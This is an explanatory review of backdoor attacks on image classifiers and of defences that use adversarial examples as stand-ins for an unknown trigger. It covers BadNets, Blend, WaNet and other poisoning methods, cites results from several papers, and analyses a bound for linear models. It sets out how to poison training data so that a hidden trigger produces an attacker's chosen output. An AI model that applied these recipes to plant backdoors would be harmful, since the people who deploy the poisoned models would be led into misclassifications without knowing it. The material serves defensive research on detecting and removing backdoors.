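# Adversarial examples as substitutes for an unknown backdoor trigger

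## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the unlearning of triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular signal, the trigger, which makes it give the output the attacker chose. In an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, the trigger may be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the picture, and the output is usually one fixed class, the target class. An adversarial example is an ordinary image with a tiny perturbation computed to make the network misclassify it. It exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and conventionally trained networks have many such weaknesses.

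For years researchers mostly studied backdoors and adversarial examples separately. The two problems meet when someone who owns a backdoored network wants to repair it. If the owner knew the trigger, they could train the network on images that carry it, with their correct labels, until the network stopped reacting to it. The owner does not know the trigger, but can generate adversarial examples from the network itself without knowing anything about the attack. This makes adversarial examples a candidate substitute for the trigger.

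### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Few organisations train every network they use. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes two ways this exposes them to attack. A firm may outsource training to a provider who returns a backdoored network, or a developer may download a backdoored network from a public repository and adapt it. An attacker with less access can still slip altered images into someone else's training data.

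CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, dogs and trucks. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of them (10%) at random, stamps the same small white square into a corner of each and changes the label to "airplane". Training then adjusts the network's weights as usual to lower the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. On the 45,000 untouched images, the network lowers the loss by learning what dogs and trucks look like. This doesn't help with the stamped images, because a stamped dog still looks like a dog and only the square explains its label. The network therefore learns that the square means "airplane", whatever else the image contains.

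Write f for the trained network, x for an image, y for its correct class and l for the target class. The attacker wants

f(x) = y and f(Trigger(x)) = l.

This is an all-to-one attack, since the model assigns every triggered image to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, the model assigns triggered images from each true class y to a different class, usually the next, so that f(Trigger(x)) = y + 1.

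Clean accuracy (ACC) is the percentage of ordinary test images that a network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a patch, and their network reached an ACC of 94.67% and an ASR of 100%. An owner who tested it only on ordinary images would see no sign of the backdoor. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored network had a slightly lower error rate on clean images (0.48%) than the network without a backdoor (0.50%). They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored detector labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

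Purification means changing the weights so that f(Trigger(x)) = y while ACC stays high. ASR measures slightly less than this, because it counts only the triggered images classified as the attacker's target class. A triggered dog that the repaired network calls a cat is still an error, but ASR misses it unless cat is the target. Even a network without a backdoor will usually have an ASR above zero. A classifier with 94% accuracy misclassifies 6% of images, and if those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.7% of images land in any given wrong class. An ASR near 1% on CIFAR-10 is therefore roughly what a clean network would show.

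### Five attacks that recur

BadNets is the patch attack just described. Blend, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced, mixes a second picture into the whole image:

α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where k is the overlay (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise) and α sets how strongly it shows. Their attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data, yet 115 poisoned images in a collection of about 600,000 could push the ASR above 80% on a face-recognition network. The attacker can also keep the overlay faint in the training data, where somebody might look, and make it stronger when using the backdoor later.

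In both attacks the poisoned images carry false labels, which a careful inspector could notice. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, avoided this with an attack that later papers call SIG. They altered only images that already belonged to the target class and kept the labels unchanged. For traffic signs the trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes, Δ·sin(2πjf/m), where j is the pixel's column, m the width of the image, f the number of waves across it and Δ their strength. The network is less likely to rely on the stripes, since the real features of the class predict the label just as well, so the attacker has to poison more of the class. On handwritten digits the attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class's images carried the trigger.

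The remaining two attacks do not use a fixed trigger pattern, and both assume the attacker controls the whole training process. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a generator network to produce a different trigger for each image and trained the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.32%, while images carrying another image's trigger were still classified correctly 88.16% of the time.

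*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a trigger that warps the image instead of adding anything to it. Nguyen and Tran drew random displacements on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, smoothed them into a warping field that covers the whole image, and applied that same field to every triggered image. People asked to tell triggered images from clean ones were wrong in 28% of cases for WaNet and in less than 8% for each of the older attacks in the test.

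### What the defender has to work with

A defender's options depend largely on the available data. Most published repairs rely on a small clean set. Mu and colleagues, for example, gave every method in their comparison 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 correctly labelled images without triggers.

Removing a backdoor is harder when the defender has only poisoned data, because fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) on such data can reinforce the association that the defender wants to break. The data may be the original training set, with no indication of which images the attacker altered, or a small repair set that includes some triggered images. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second case.

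Some defenders have only the network's weights and no data. Someone who downloads a model trained on private photographs may be in this position.

### Reconstructing the trigger in order to unlearn it

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the network on a clean set in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. But clean images never contain the trigger, so this training does not directly penalise the response to it. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues tried one pass of this fine-tuning on four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, and the ASR stayed above 93% on all of them.

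Their own method first estimates the trigger. It treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest pattern that sends images of all the other classes there. The search optimises two things: a pattern Δ of pixel colours, and a mask m with values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. With A(x, m, Δ) for the image after the pattern goes on, and ℓ for the loss measured against the candidate class t, the problem is

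minimise ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m| over m and Δ, across all the clean images x.

The first term rewards patterns that change the model's prediction, and the second rewards small patterns. During the search, the algorithm adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

For most classes, the pattern is large because it has to change many pixels to make the model classify every dog, ship and frog as, say, a truck. For the backdoor's target class, the pattern can be no larger than the trigger, which already causes that misclassification. Neural Cleanse therefore measures how far each pattern's size lies from the median, divides by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, rescaled), and flags any unusually small pattern whose score exceeds 2.

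To unlearn the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training data, added the reconstructed pattern to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned for one pass. On the four BadNets-style networks, the attack success rate fell from at least 97% to between 0.14% and 6.70%. Fine-tuning with the attacker's real trigger worked only slightly better, reducing the rate to between 0% and 1.41%.

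An imperfect copy of the trigger is good enough for unlearning. On the digit network, the reconstructed pattern covered 12 pixels' worth of the image, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and on a face-recognition network it was less than a third of the real trigger's size. But the reconstructed and real triggers activated the same internal neurons, which seems to matter more than whether they look alike.

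The method assumes that a single pattern works on every image. The search applies the same mask m and pattern Δ to all the clean images, but no small pattern of that kind exists for the input-aware attack, because a trigger that works on one image usually fails on another. WaNet defeats the search for a different reason. Warping moves existing pixels, so it leaves a patch of plain sky almost unchanged and shifts the edge of a wing, while a mask and a pattern put the same colours in the same place on every image. The first networks trained with warped images learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp itself, and Neural Cleanse detected them. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with other, random warps and correct labels, which forced the network to learn the chosen warp.

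Mu and colleagues measured the consequences on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | Before repair | Fine-tuning on clean images | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67 / 100.00 | 85.82 / 6.53 | 93.73 / 0.83 |
| Blend | 94.63 / 100.00 | 87.53 / 11.31 | 93.28 / 0.63 |
| SIG | 94.81 / 98.96 | 87.34 / 4.14 | 92.23 / 1.79 |
| Input-aware | 94.65 / 99.24 | 94.00 / 8.77 | 94.65 / 99.24 |
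| WaNet | 94.15 / 99.50 | 93.42 / 12.80 | 94.15 / 99.50 |

For the last two attacks, the figures before and after Neural Cleanse match to the second decimal, which suggests that the search flagged no class and the unlearning never ran. The same happened with the all-to-all versions of all five attacks, even with a plain patch. A patch that turns dogs into frogs and frogs into horses gives no single class an unusually small pattern. Clean fine-tuning did far better here than in Wang and colleagues' test, though it lowered accuracy by seven to nine points for the three fixed-pattern attacks. Its results evidently depend a great deal on how long and how aggressively one fine-tunes.

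Neural Cleanse does have some effect on WaNet in a larger dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Mu and colleagues found that it cut the ASR from 99.92% to 34.21%, which is still a poor repair. More importantly, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that reconstruction need not look for a fixed pattern. They trained a small network to transform images the way the trigger does, and required the transformed images to produce similar values in a particular group of the backdoored model's internal neurons. Using ten clean images per class, they reduced the ASR to 0.26% on average in tests that included WaNet and the input-aware attack. Their search is more elaborate, and it still assumes that triggers change the image only slightly and affect the model's internal neurons in a common way.

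A substitute that needs no model of the trigger would avoid both the search and the assumptions. It would have to activate the backdoor on many different images, and the defender would have to be able to make it using only the network.

### Untargeted adversarial examples

The candidate is the untargeted adversarial example. Given an image x with correct class y, one looks for a perturbation r that solves

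maximise L(f(x + r), y) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

L is again the loss, so raising it pushes the network away from the right answer. The norm ‖r‖ measures the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation budget, limits that size. Under the common L∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel, whereas under the L2 norm it limits the overall change, which may then be concentrated in a few places.

The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. Under an L∞ budget one step reads

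x′ = Π( x + α·sign(∇L) ).

For each pixel, the sign of the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, ignoring the gradient's size. The step size is α, and Π projects the result back into the budget around the original image. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel of brightness 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 moves to 122 on the first step if brightening it raises the loss. Every other pixel with a nonzero gradient also moves by 2, in its own direction. The attacker then recomputes the gradient and repeats. After four steps in the same direction, the pixel reaches 128. A fifth would take it to 130, outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 128. An older method, FGSM, takes a single step of size ε, the full budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) mentions attacks that run for thousands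 of steps to measure a network's robustness accurately.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which chooses the network's weights to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation PGD can find. Adversarial fine-tuning applies much the same method to a network that already has a backdoor.

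A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and minimises L(f(x + r), t). A defender who wanted to imitate the trigger this way would first have to know the backdoor's target class, or try every class as Neural Cleanse does. An untargeted attack needs no t, because any confident mistake satisfies its objective. The network's weak points determine which mistake results, and in a backdoored network they often lead to the backdoor's target class.

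## Where adversarial examples of a backdoored network land

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as the network gives any wrong answer, so researchers often count the errors and ignore which class the network assigned to each image. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out this gap in many large studies of adversarial attacks. The assigned class matters for a backdoored network because errors concentrated in the backdoor's target class may mean that adversarial examples are partly substituting for the trigger. The measure used here is the target-class share, the fraction of untargeted adversarial examples that the network assigns to the target class.

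### The original measurement

Mu and colleagues made adversarial examples from 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images. They attacked a clean network and networks with a WaNet backdoor, setting the backdoor's target to each of the ten classes in turn. On the clean network, the adversarial examples were spread roughly evenly over the wrong classes. On the backdoored networks, more than 40% were classified as the target class, whichever class that was.

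With ten classes, each image has nine wrong classes, so an even spread would send 1/9 of the images, or 11%, to any one of them. A share of 40% is 3.6 times that. The 11% baseline is slightly too high if the sample includes images from the target class, because an attack can only move those images out of it. If they make up a tenth of the sample, an even spread sends 10% of all images to the target class, and the share can't exceed 90%.

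When the backdoor's target class changed from one network to another, the surplus of adversarial examples moved with it. This is much stronger evidence than one network could provide, because a class might attract errors for ordinary reasons, such as being varied or resembling many other classes. A surplus with those causes would have stayed in the same class.

In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, so no single class should receive a surplus of adversarial examples. Instead, the network should classify adversarial images of dogs as frogs and adversarial images of frogs as horses, as it does with triggered images. Mu and colleagues report that it did.

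They also report the pattern for Blend and SIG, and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images with 43 classes. A wrong class picked at random there would match the target 1/42 of the time, or 2.4%. They plotted 15 randomly chosen GTSRB classes, and the most common prediction matched the target.

Niu and colleagues extended the test to larger photographs, using ten randomly chosen classes from ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. The number of classes is unchanged, so chance is still 11%. They also tried perturbations limited in the L∞ norm as well as the L2 norm, and the C&W attack as well as PGD. C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, while PGD looks for the most damaging one within a fixed size limit. They report the same pattern each time but give no percentages.

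The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error. If that change usually leads to the target class, then the target class is usually the nearest wrong class. In a clean network, the nearest wrong class for a picture of a dog would more likely be cat.

For these figures, Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each backdoor attack. A defender doesn't know which attack was used and can't do the same, so the share under one fixed setting may be lower.

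### Whether clean networks really err evenly

Other work on clean networks does not support an even spread across classes for individual images. Hou, Han and Li (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, ran PGD for 20 steps on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost half of the dogs were then classified as cats, and more than 40% of the cats as dogs, whereas an even spread would have sent about 11% to each of the other nine classes.

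They explain this through the gradient that the attack follows. The last layer of a classifier holds a weight vector w for each class and compares it with the network's internal representation of the image. For an image of class y that the network classifies correctly, the attack moves the representation in the direction

Σ p_j·w_j, summed over all wrong classes j ≠ y,

where p_j is the probability that the network already gives to class j. Suppose it gives a picture of a dog a 3% chance of being a cat and a 0.1% chance of being a truck. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, cat then pulls thirty times as hard as truck. An untargeted attack therefore behaves much like a targeted attack on whichever wrong class the network already finds most plausible.

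This is compatible with the flat totals that Mu and colleagues found. If ten equally common classes formed five pairs, such as cat and dog, and every adversarial example were classified as the partner of its true class, each class would receive 10% of the predictions. The histogram of predicted classes would be flat, even though anyone who knew an example's true class could predict its wrong label.

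Handwritten digits show both the pairing between true and predicted classes and a mild imbalance in the totals for each predicted class. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an untargeted attack turned 53.5% of 4s and none of the 1s into 9s. Averaging the published percentages over the ten true digits shows that about 14.5% of adversarial examples were classified as 9, compared with 10% for an even spread.

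Much larger concentrations are possible with more classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) tested an attack that alters images with a small 5 × 5 filter, tuned on 1,000 examples, against a ResNet classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With the fainter of two settings, 39.1% of the successful adversarial examples landed in the class "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected from an even spread. With the stronger setting, the top class was "swing", at 20.1%. Filtering is very different from PGD, and a filter tuned on many images probably leaves a similar texture on all of them, which could plausibly look like a fine mesh. Still, one class took about as large a share as the target class did in the WaNet networks, even though the experiment involved no backdoor.

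None of this seriously weakens the all-to-one result on CIFAR-10, because the surplus moved with the target class. The all-to-all result should be compared with the clean network's rate for each pair of classes, because some pairs are naturally similar. In CIFAR-10's numbering, automobile follows airplane and truck follows ship. If a large share of adversarial examples made from ships were classified as trucks, that would be little evidence of a backdoor unless the share was smaller in the clean network.

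A defender cannot conclude that a class is a backdoor's target just because unusually many adversarial examples land in it. On a network with many classes, this can happen with a class such as "window screen" that no backdoor targets.

### Vision transformers and datasets with more classes

All the backdoored networks so far were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on vision transformers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. They downloaded backdoored models from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data poisoned. They then ran five steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 8 brightness levels per pixel. The backdoor's target was class 0 in every model.

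Their tests include three attacks not yet described here. TrojanNN places a visible patch, derived from a trained network, in a fixed part of the image. SSBA adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image. BPP slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

Karayalçin and colleagues list how many of 3,200 perturbed images each model assigned to the target class. The table gives those counts as percentages. Each cell shows the results for 1%, 5% and 10% poisoning, in that order, and a dash marks a combination they did not test.

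| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.2 / 14.8 / 19.6 | 0.6 / 5.5 / 7.6 | – |
| Blend | 21.0 / 18.3 / 19.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 | – |
| TrojanNN | 18.3 / 19.9 / 17.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 2.9 / 3.1 |
| Input-aware | – | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | – |
| WaNet | 11.4 / 34.7 / 37.6 | 1.9 / 1.9 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 8.0 / 4.6 |
| SSBA | 16.8 / 17.0 / 15.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 3.9 / 3.8 / 69.5 |
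| BPP | 32.2 / 59.3 / 20.5 | 28.9 / 31.2 / 41.5 | – |
| Even spread | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, the share for WaNet was 37.6%, close to the original result of more than 40% for the convolutional networks. The other five attacks gave between 16% and 21% at the same poisoning rate, which is above chance but less than twice chance.

On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1/99 or about 1%, the effect disappears for several attacks. Untargeted PGD sent 0.2% of the images to the target class in networks backdoored with Blend, and 0.6% to 0.8% in those backdoored with TrojanNN. Weak backdoors don't explain this, because with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 99.5% for Blend and 99.7% for TrojanNN.

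BPP is the main exception. On CIFAR-100, 41.5% of adversarial examples for the BPP model landed in the target class, which is about forty times chance, whereas the original 40% on CIFAR-10 was about four times chance. For BadNets and WaNet, the shares were several times chance at the highest poisoning rate, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that similar numbers of adversarial examples landed in other classes in those models.

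The moderate figures are hard to interpret because the target was always class 0. On CIFAR-10, where class 0 is airplane, its share of adversarial examples stayed between 16% and 21% for Blend, TrojanNN and SSBA, however much data the attacker poisoned. Perhaps these transformers tend to mistake perturbed images for airplanes with or without a backdoor. The same could be true on Tiny-ImageNet, where class 0's share was between 2.9% and 4.7% for seven of the nine models, or six to nine times chance. Running the same adversarial attack on a clean transformer would settle this, but the comparison covers only backdoored models.

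When the share grows with the amount of poisoned data, the backdoor is a more likely cause than the class's natural popularity, which would not obviously increase with the strength of a backdoor. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the share rose from 11.4%, about chance, to 37.6%. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.6% to 7.6% while the attack success rate rose from 39.5% to 85.8%.

Even so, the share can vary a lot between individual models. SSBA's share on Tiny-ImageNet rose from 3.8% with 5% of the data poisoned to 69.5% with 10%, while BPP's share on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.3% to 20.5% over the same increase. Each figure comes from one trained model, so we can't tell how much of each change is due to the poisoning rate and how much to variation between training runs.

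### Aiming PGD at the target class

Targeted attacks show that small perturbations can activate the backdoor in some convolutional networks. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) aimed PGD at the backdoor's target class and often found perturbations that activated the backdoor. PGD did this about as reliably as a method they had designed for the purpose, which uses knowledge of the real trigger. It is still unknown whether an untargeted attack will find such perturbations before it finds an ordinary misclassification.

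Where the adversarial examples land could easily depend on the attack settings. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class has the strongest influence on its first steps, and a different norm, budget or number of steps may change which class the examples end up in.

### What the share depends on

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is largely confined to datasets with few classes. Their table supports this for most attacks. Blend, for example, drops from about 20% on CIFAR-10 to 0.2% on CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that with a hundred classes, almost every image has a close neighbour, such as another kind of tree or another small mammal, and a small perturbation reaches that neighbour first.

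The number of classes cannot be the only factor, however. The largest share in the table, 69.5%, comes from the dataset with the most classes. On convolutional networks, Mu and colleagues saw the pattern with the 43 classes of GTSRB and also report it for the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. Training one architecture on ten, thirty and then a hundred of CIFAR-100's classes, with the same number of images in each, would isolate the effect of class count, but none of these studies did that.

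The trigger's visibility also seems to matter. With a budget of 8/255, PGD can imitate a slight warp or a small loss of colour depth, but it cannot produce a white square on a dark image. This fits the high shares for BPP and for WaNet on CIFAR-10, and in both attacks the perturbation also shifts the model's internal activations in a similar direction to the trigger. On CIFAR-100, however, BadNets, which uses a visible patch, had a higher share than WaNet at the two higher poisoning rates, and SSBA had a share near zero despite its nearly invisible trigger. The attacks also differ in how they train the network and in whether the trigger changes from image to image, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of visibility. A cleaner test would vary only the overlay strength in a single attack, such as Blend.

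Architecture is the least certain of the three. The measurements on transformers and convolutional networks came from different research groups, which used different budgets and numbers of steps. Nobody has put the same backdoor into both architectures and attacked both with the same settings. Within the transformers alone, the share on CIFAR-100 ranged from almost nothing for SSBA to 41.5% for BPP, so something other than architecture must cause at least some of the variation.

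The safest assumption for a defender is that a large share of adversarial examples often lands in the target class when the trigger is faint and the dataset is small, and that the share is unpredictable otherwise. The share is also hard to check in practice, because calculating it requires knowing the target class.

### Starting from triggered images

All these experiments start from clean images, but Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from triggered ones in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD to push each image out of the target class, then recorded how many steps this took and which class the image ended up in.

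The experiments used six ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with 10% of its training data poisoned by a different attack: BadNets, Blend, SIG, TrojanNN, the input-aware attack and WaNet. Each PGD step changed a pixel by at most 1/255, so the number of steps is a rough measure of distance. If an image's predicted class flips after three steps, no pixel has moved by more than 3/255.

Triggered images took more steps to flip than clean ones under all six attacks. The gap was wider for TrojanNN, WaNet and the input-aware attack than for BadNets and Blend. Some triggered images still flipped early, so the two groups overlapped, and the typical number of steps varied between attacks. No single cut-off would separate triggered from clean images in every case, which complicated the defence that Yin and colleagues based on this gap.

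When the triggered images did flip, at least 40% of them went to their true class, again under all six attacks. An even spread over the nine non-target classes would again put 11% there, but that is a weak baseline for this experiment because a triggered dog still looks like a dog apart from the trigger. If the perturbation stops the network from responding to the trigger, one would expect it to predict "dog".

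Karayalçin and colleagues repeated this test on their vision transformers, with 15 steps of PGD and the same budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, roughly 20% to 50% of the triggered images whose predicted class changed went back to their true class. The paper describes this trend as somewhat weaker than the one Yin and colleagues reported, but the rate is far above the 1% expected by chance, and the true class was still the most common new prediction.

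The CIFAR-10 results are no weaker for most attacks. With 10% of the data poisoned, the share of triggered images that returned to their true class was 71% for SSBA, 68% for BadNets, 65% for Blend, 60% for WaNet, 47% for BPP and 30% for TrojanNN. On Tiny-ImageNet at the same poisoning rate, the share ranged from 5% for TrojanNN to 16% for WaNet, compared with 0.5% by chance.

The counts for TrojanNN are probably low because few of its triggered images left the target class at all. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, only 156 of 3,200 triggered images (5%) returned to their true class, yet Karayalçin and colleagues give the rate as 47.6%. Both figures can be right if the percentage leaves out images that never flipped. In that case, only about 330 images, or one in ten, left the target class within 15 steps. This agrees with the finding that triggered images are hard to move, and that TrojanNN's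 are among the hardest.

The finding that adversarial perturbations return triggered images to their true class has so far held up better than the original observation that they move clean images to the target class. The difference is clearest for Blend on CIFAR-100, where PGD took only 0.2% of clean images to the target class but 22% to 25% of triggered images back to their true class. Disabling the trigger is enough to return a triggered image to its true class, because the rest of the image still supports that class. To move a clean image to the target class, the perturbation has to activate the backdoor rather than cause one of the network's many other possible errors.

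## Why perturbation and trigger move the network the same way

Mu and colleagues conjecture that backdoor neurons explain why a backdoored network assigns adversarial examples to the target class. These neurons respond strongly to the trigger as a result of training on poisoned data. Exciting them changes the output a lot with only a small change to the pixels, so an adversarial attack tends to excite them even without information about the trigger.

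If the conjecture is right, a perturbed image and a triggered image should produce similar activations inside the network and receive the same label.

### Distances between internal features

Mu and colleagues checked this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images by comparing features, the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which the final layer uses to choose a class. For each image, they measured how far the triggered version's features were from those of two adversarial examples, one made by attacking a clean network and one by attacking the backdoored network. For WaNet, the distance was 48.13 for the clean network's adversarial example and 15.85 for the backdoored network's. It also fell for SIG (from 135.91 to 78.18), Blend (from 124.22 to 75.09) and the input-aware attack (from 40.42 to 28.66).

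Niu and colleagues instead started from the backdoored network's adversarial example and measured its distance to the triggered image and to the clean network's adversarial example. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, these distances were 0.90 and 2.64. The triggered image was closer for all five attacks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The 0.90 here and the 15.85 above are nominally distances between the same pair of images, so the two papers presumably scaled the features differently, and only comparisons within each paper mean much.

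Neither comparison shows that the two images reached the target class in the same way. Any image that the network classifies as an airplane must have features that score highly for "airplane", whether it is a triggered dog, a perturbed dog or a real airplane. Niu and colleagues attribute the similarity in features to both kinds of image moving towards the target class. In their two-dimensional plot of the features, ordinary target-class images also lie in the same band as the triggered and perturbed ones.

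The change of class may not account for the whole effect. For WaNet, the average distance fell by two-thirds. If the adversarial examples outside the target class stayed as far from the triggered images as before, a drop that large would require at least two-thirds of the examples to land exactly on the triggered images. Something else probably changed too, possibly just the overall scale of the features, which varies between networks. A better control would compare the triggered images with ordinary images of the target class.

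### A theorem for linear classifiers

Both papers also give a theorem about a simpler model, a linear classifier with no hidden neurons. Each class j has a weight vector w_j, and its score for an image x is w_j·x. The trigger is a fixed pattern P added to the image, so it changes the score of class j by w_j·P. For the backdoor to work, the target class's weight vector must point partly along P. The gradient that an adversarial attack follows is a combination of these same weight vectors, so the perturbation should also point partly along P.

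The theorem says how much. Let r be the perturbation and r_P its projection onto the direction of P. Then

|r_P| / |r| ≥ cA / √( c²A² + (A + B)² ),

with c = √2 − 1, A = n·|P|² and B = √2·K / (e^τ + K).

Here n is the number of poisoned training images, |P| is the length of the trigger as a vector of pixel changes, K is the number of classes, and the margin τ measures how clearly the classifier separates the clean training images. The theorem assumes that the classifier classifies all of these clean images correctly, that they lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full pixel space, and that the perturbation budget is small.

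The ratio on the left is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the trigger. It is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a typical attack, A is far larger than B. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a white 3 × 3 square on a black background changes 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours) by 1 each, so |P|² = 27. With 5,000 poisoned images, A is 135,000, while B can never exceed √2. The bound then becomes

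c / √(c² + 1) = 0.414 / 1.082 = 0.383,

which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees. Squaring 0.383 gives 0.146, so the theorem guarantees that only about 15% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the trigger. Poisoning more images can't raise this guarantee.

A weak trigger gives a lower figure. Take ten poisoned images, |P|² = 0.01, ten classes and a margin of 5. Then A = 0.1 and B = 14.14 / 158.4 = 0.089, and the bound is

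0.0414 / √(0.0017 + 0.0358) = 0.21.

That is an angle of about 78 degrees, with less than 5% of the squared length along the trigger.

Even an angle of 67.5 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.38, is far closer than chance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 0.018. But both papers conclude from the theorem that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, which an angle of up to 67.5 degrees doesn't support. The theorem only gives a minimum alignment, so the true alignment may be much closer.

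The theorem also covers the wrong attacks for its purpose. SIG's stripes fit the formula x + P exactly, but WaNet and the input-aware attack do not add one fixed P. Because B hardly matters once A is large, the guarantee is the same for 100 classes as for ten, so the theorem does not explain why the surplus in the target class disappears for Blend on CIFAR-100.

### Comparing directions layer by layer

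Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the earlier layers of their vision transformers, where the eventual class has less influence on the activations. They took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger, and recorded a given layer's activations for both. The average difference between the paired activations is the direction in which the trigger moves them.

They confirmed that this direction controls the backdoor rather than merely accompanying it. Across 33 models with strong backdoors, adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class. They then altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations along this direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The main exception was Blend on CIFAR-100, where the backdoor partly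 survived.

Karayalçin and colleagues then ran untargeted PGD on clean images and computed how each perturbation changed the activations. They compared this change with the trigger's direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They did this only for the class token, the part of the activations that gathers information from the rest of the image and is used to make the final prediction.

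The table gives their average similarities for CIFAR-100 with 5% of the training data poisoned. In each cell, the first figure is for adversarial examples that the network assigned to the target class, and the second is for the rest. Layer 6 is about halfway through the network, and layer 11 is the last one they list.

| Attack | Examples in target class | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 175 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.02 |
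| TrojanNN | 24 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| WaNet | 60 | 0.68 / −0.12 | 0.73 / −0.05 |
| BPP | 999 | 0.77 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.16 |

In layer 11, for all four attacks, examples that reached the target class resemble the trigger more than those that landed in other classes. Sharing a class could explain this by itself. In layer 6, the two groups barely differ for BadNets and TrojanNN, so reaching the target class isn't enough to produce a resemblance there. The large differences in layer 6 for WaNet and BPP are therefore good evidence that PGD used the backdoor. For BPP, even the examples that landed in other classes moved somewhat in the trigger's direction.

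The perturbations do not seem to be copies of the trigger. For WaNet, the two groups had almost the same similarity in layer 4 (−0.20 and −0.21), and the target-class group's similarity was only 0.05 in layer 5 but rose to 0.68 in layer 6. The perturbation and the warp start as different signals and become similar partway through the network.

The result for BadNets is harder to interpret. Information about a fixed patch reaches the class token later than information about a warp or a loss of colour depth, so layer 6 may be too early to see the backdoor in that token. By the time the information arrives, the class is also influencing the activations. Karayalçin and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that PGD can't produce a visible patch within its small perturbation budget, but their measurements fit both explanations.

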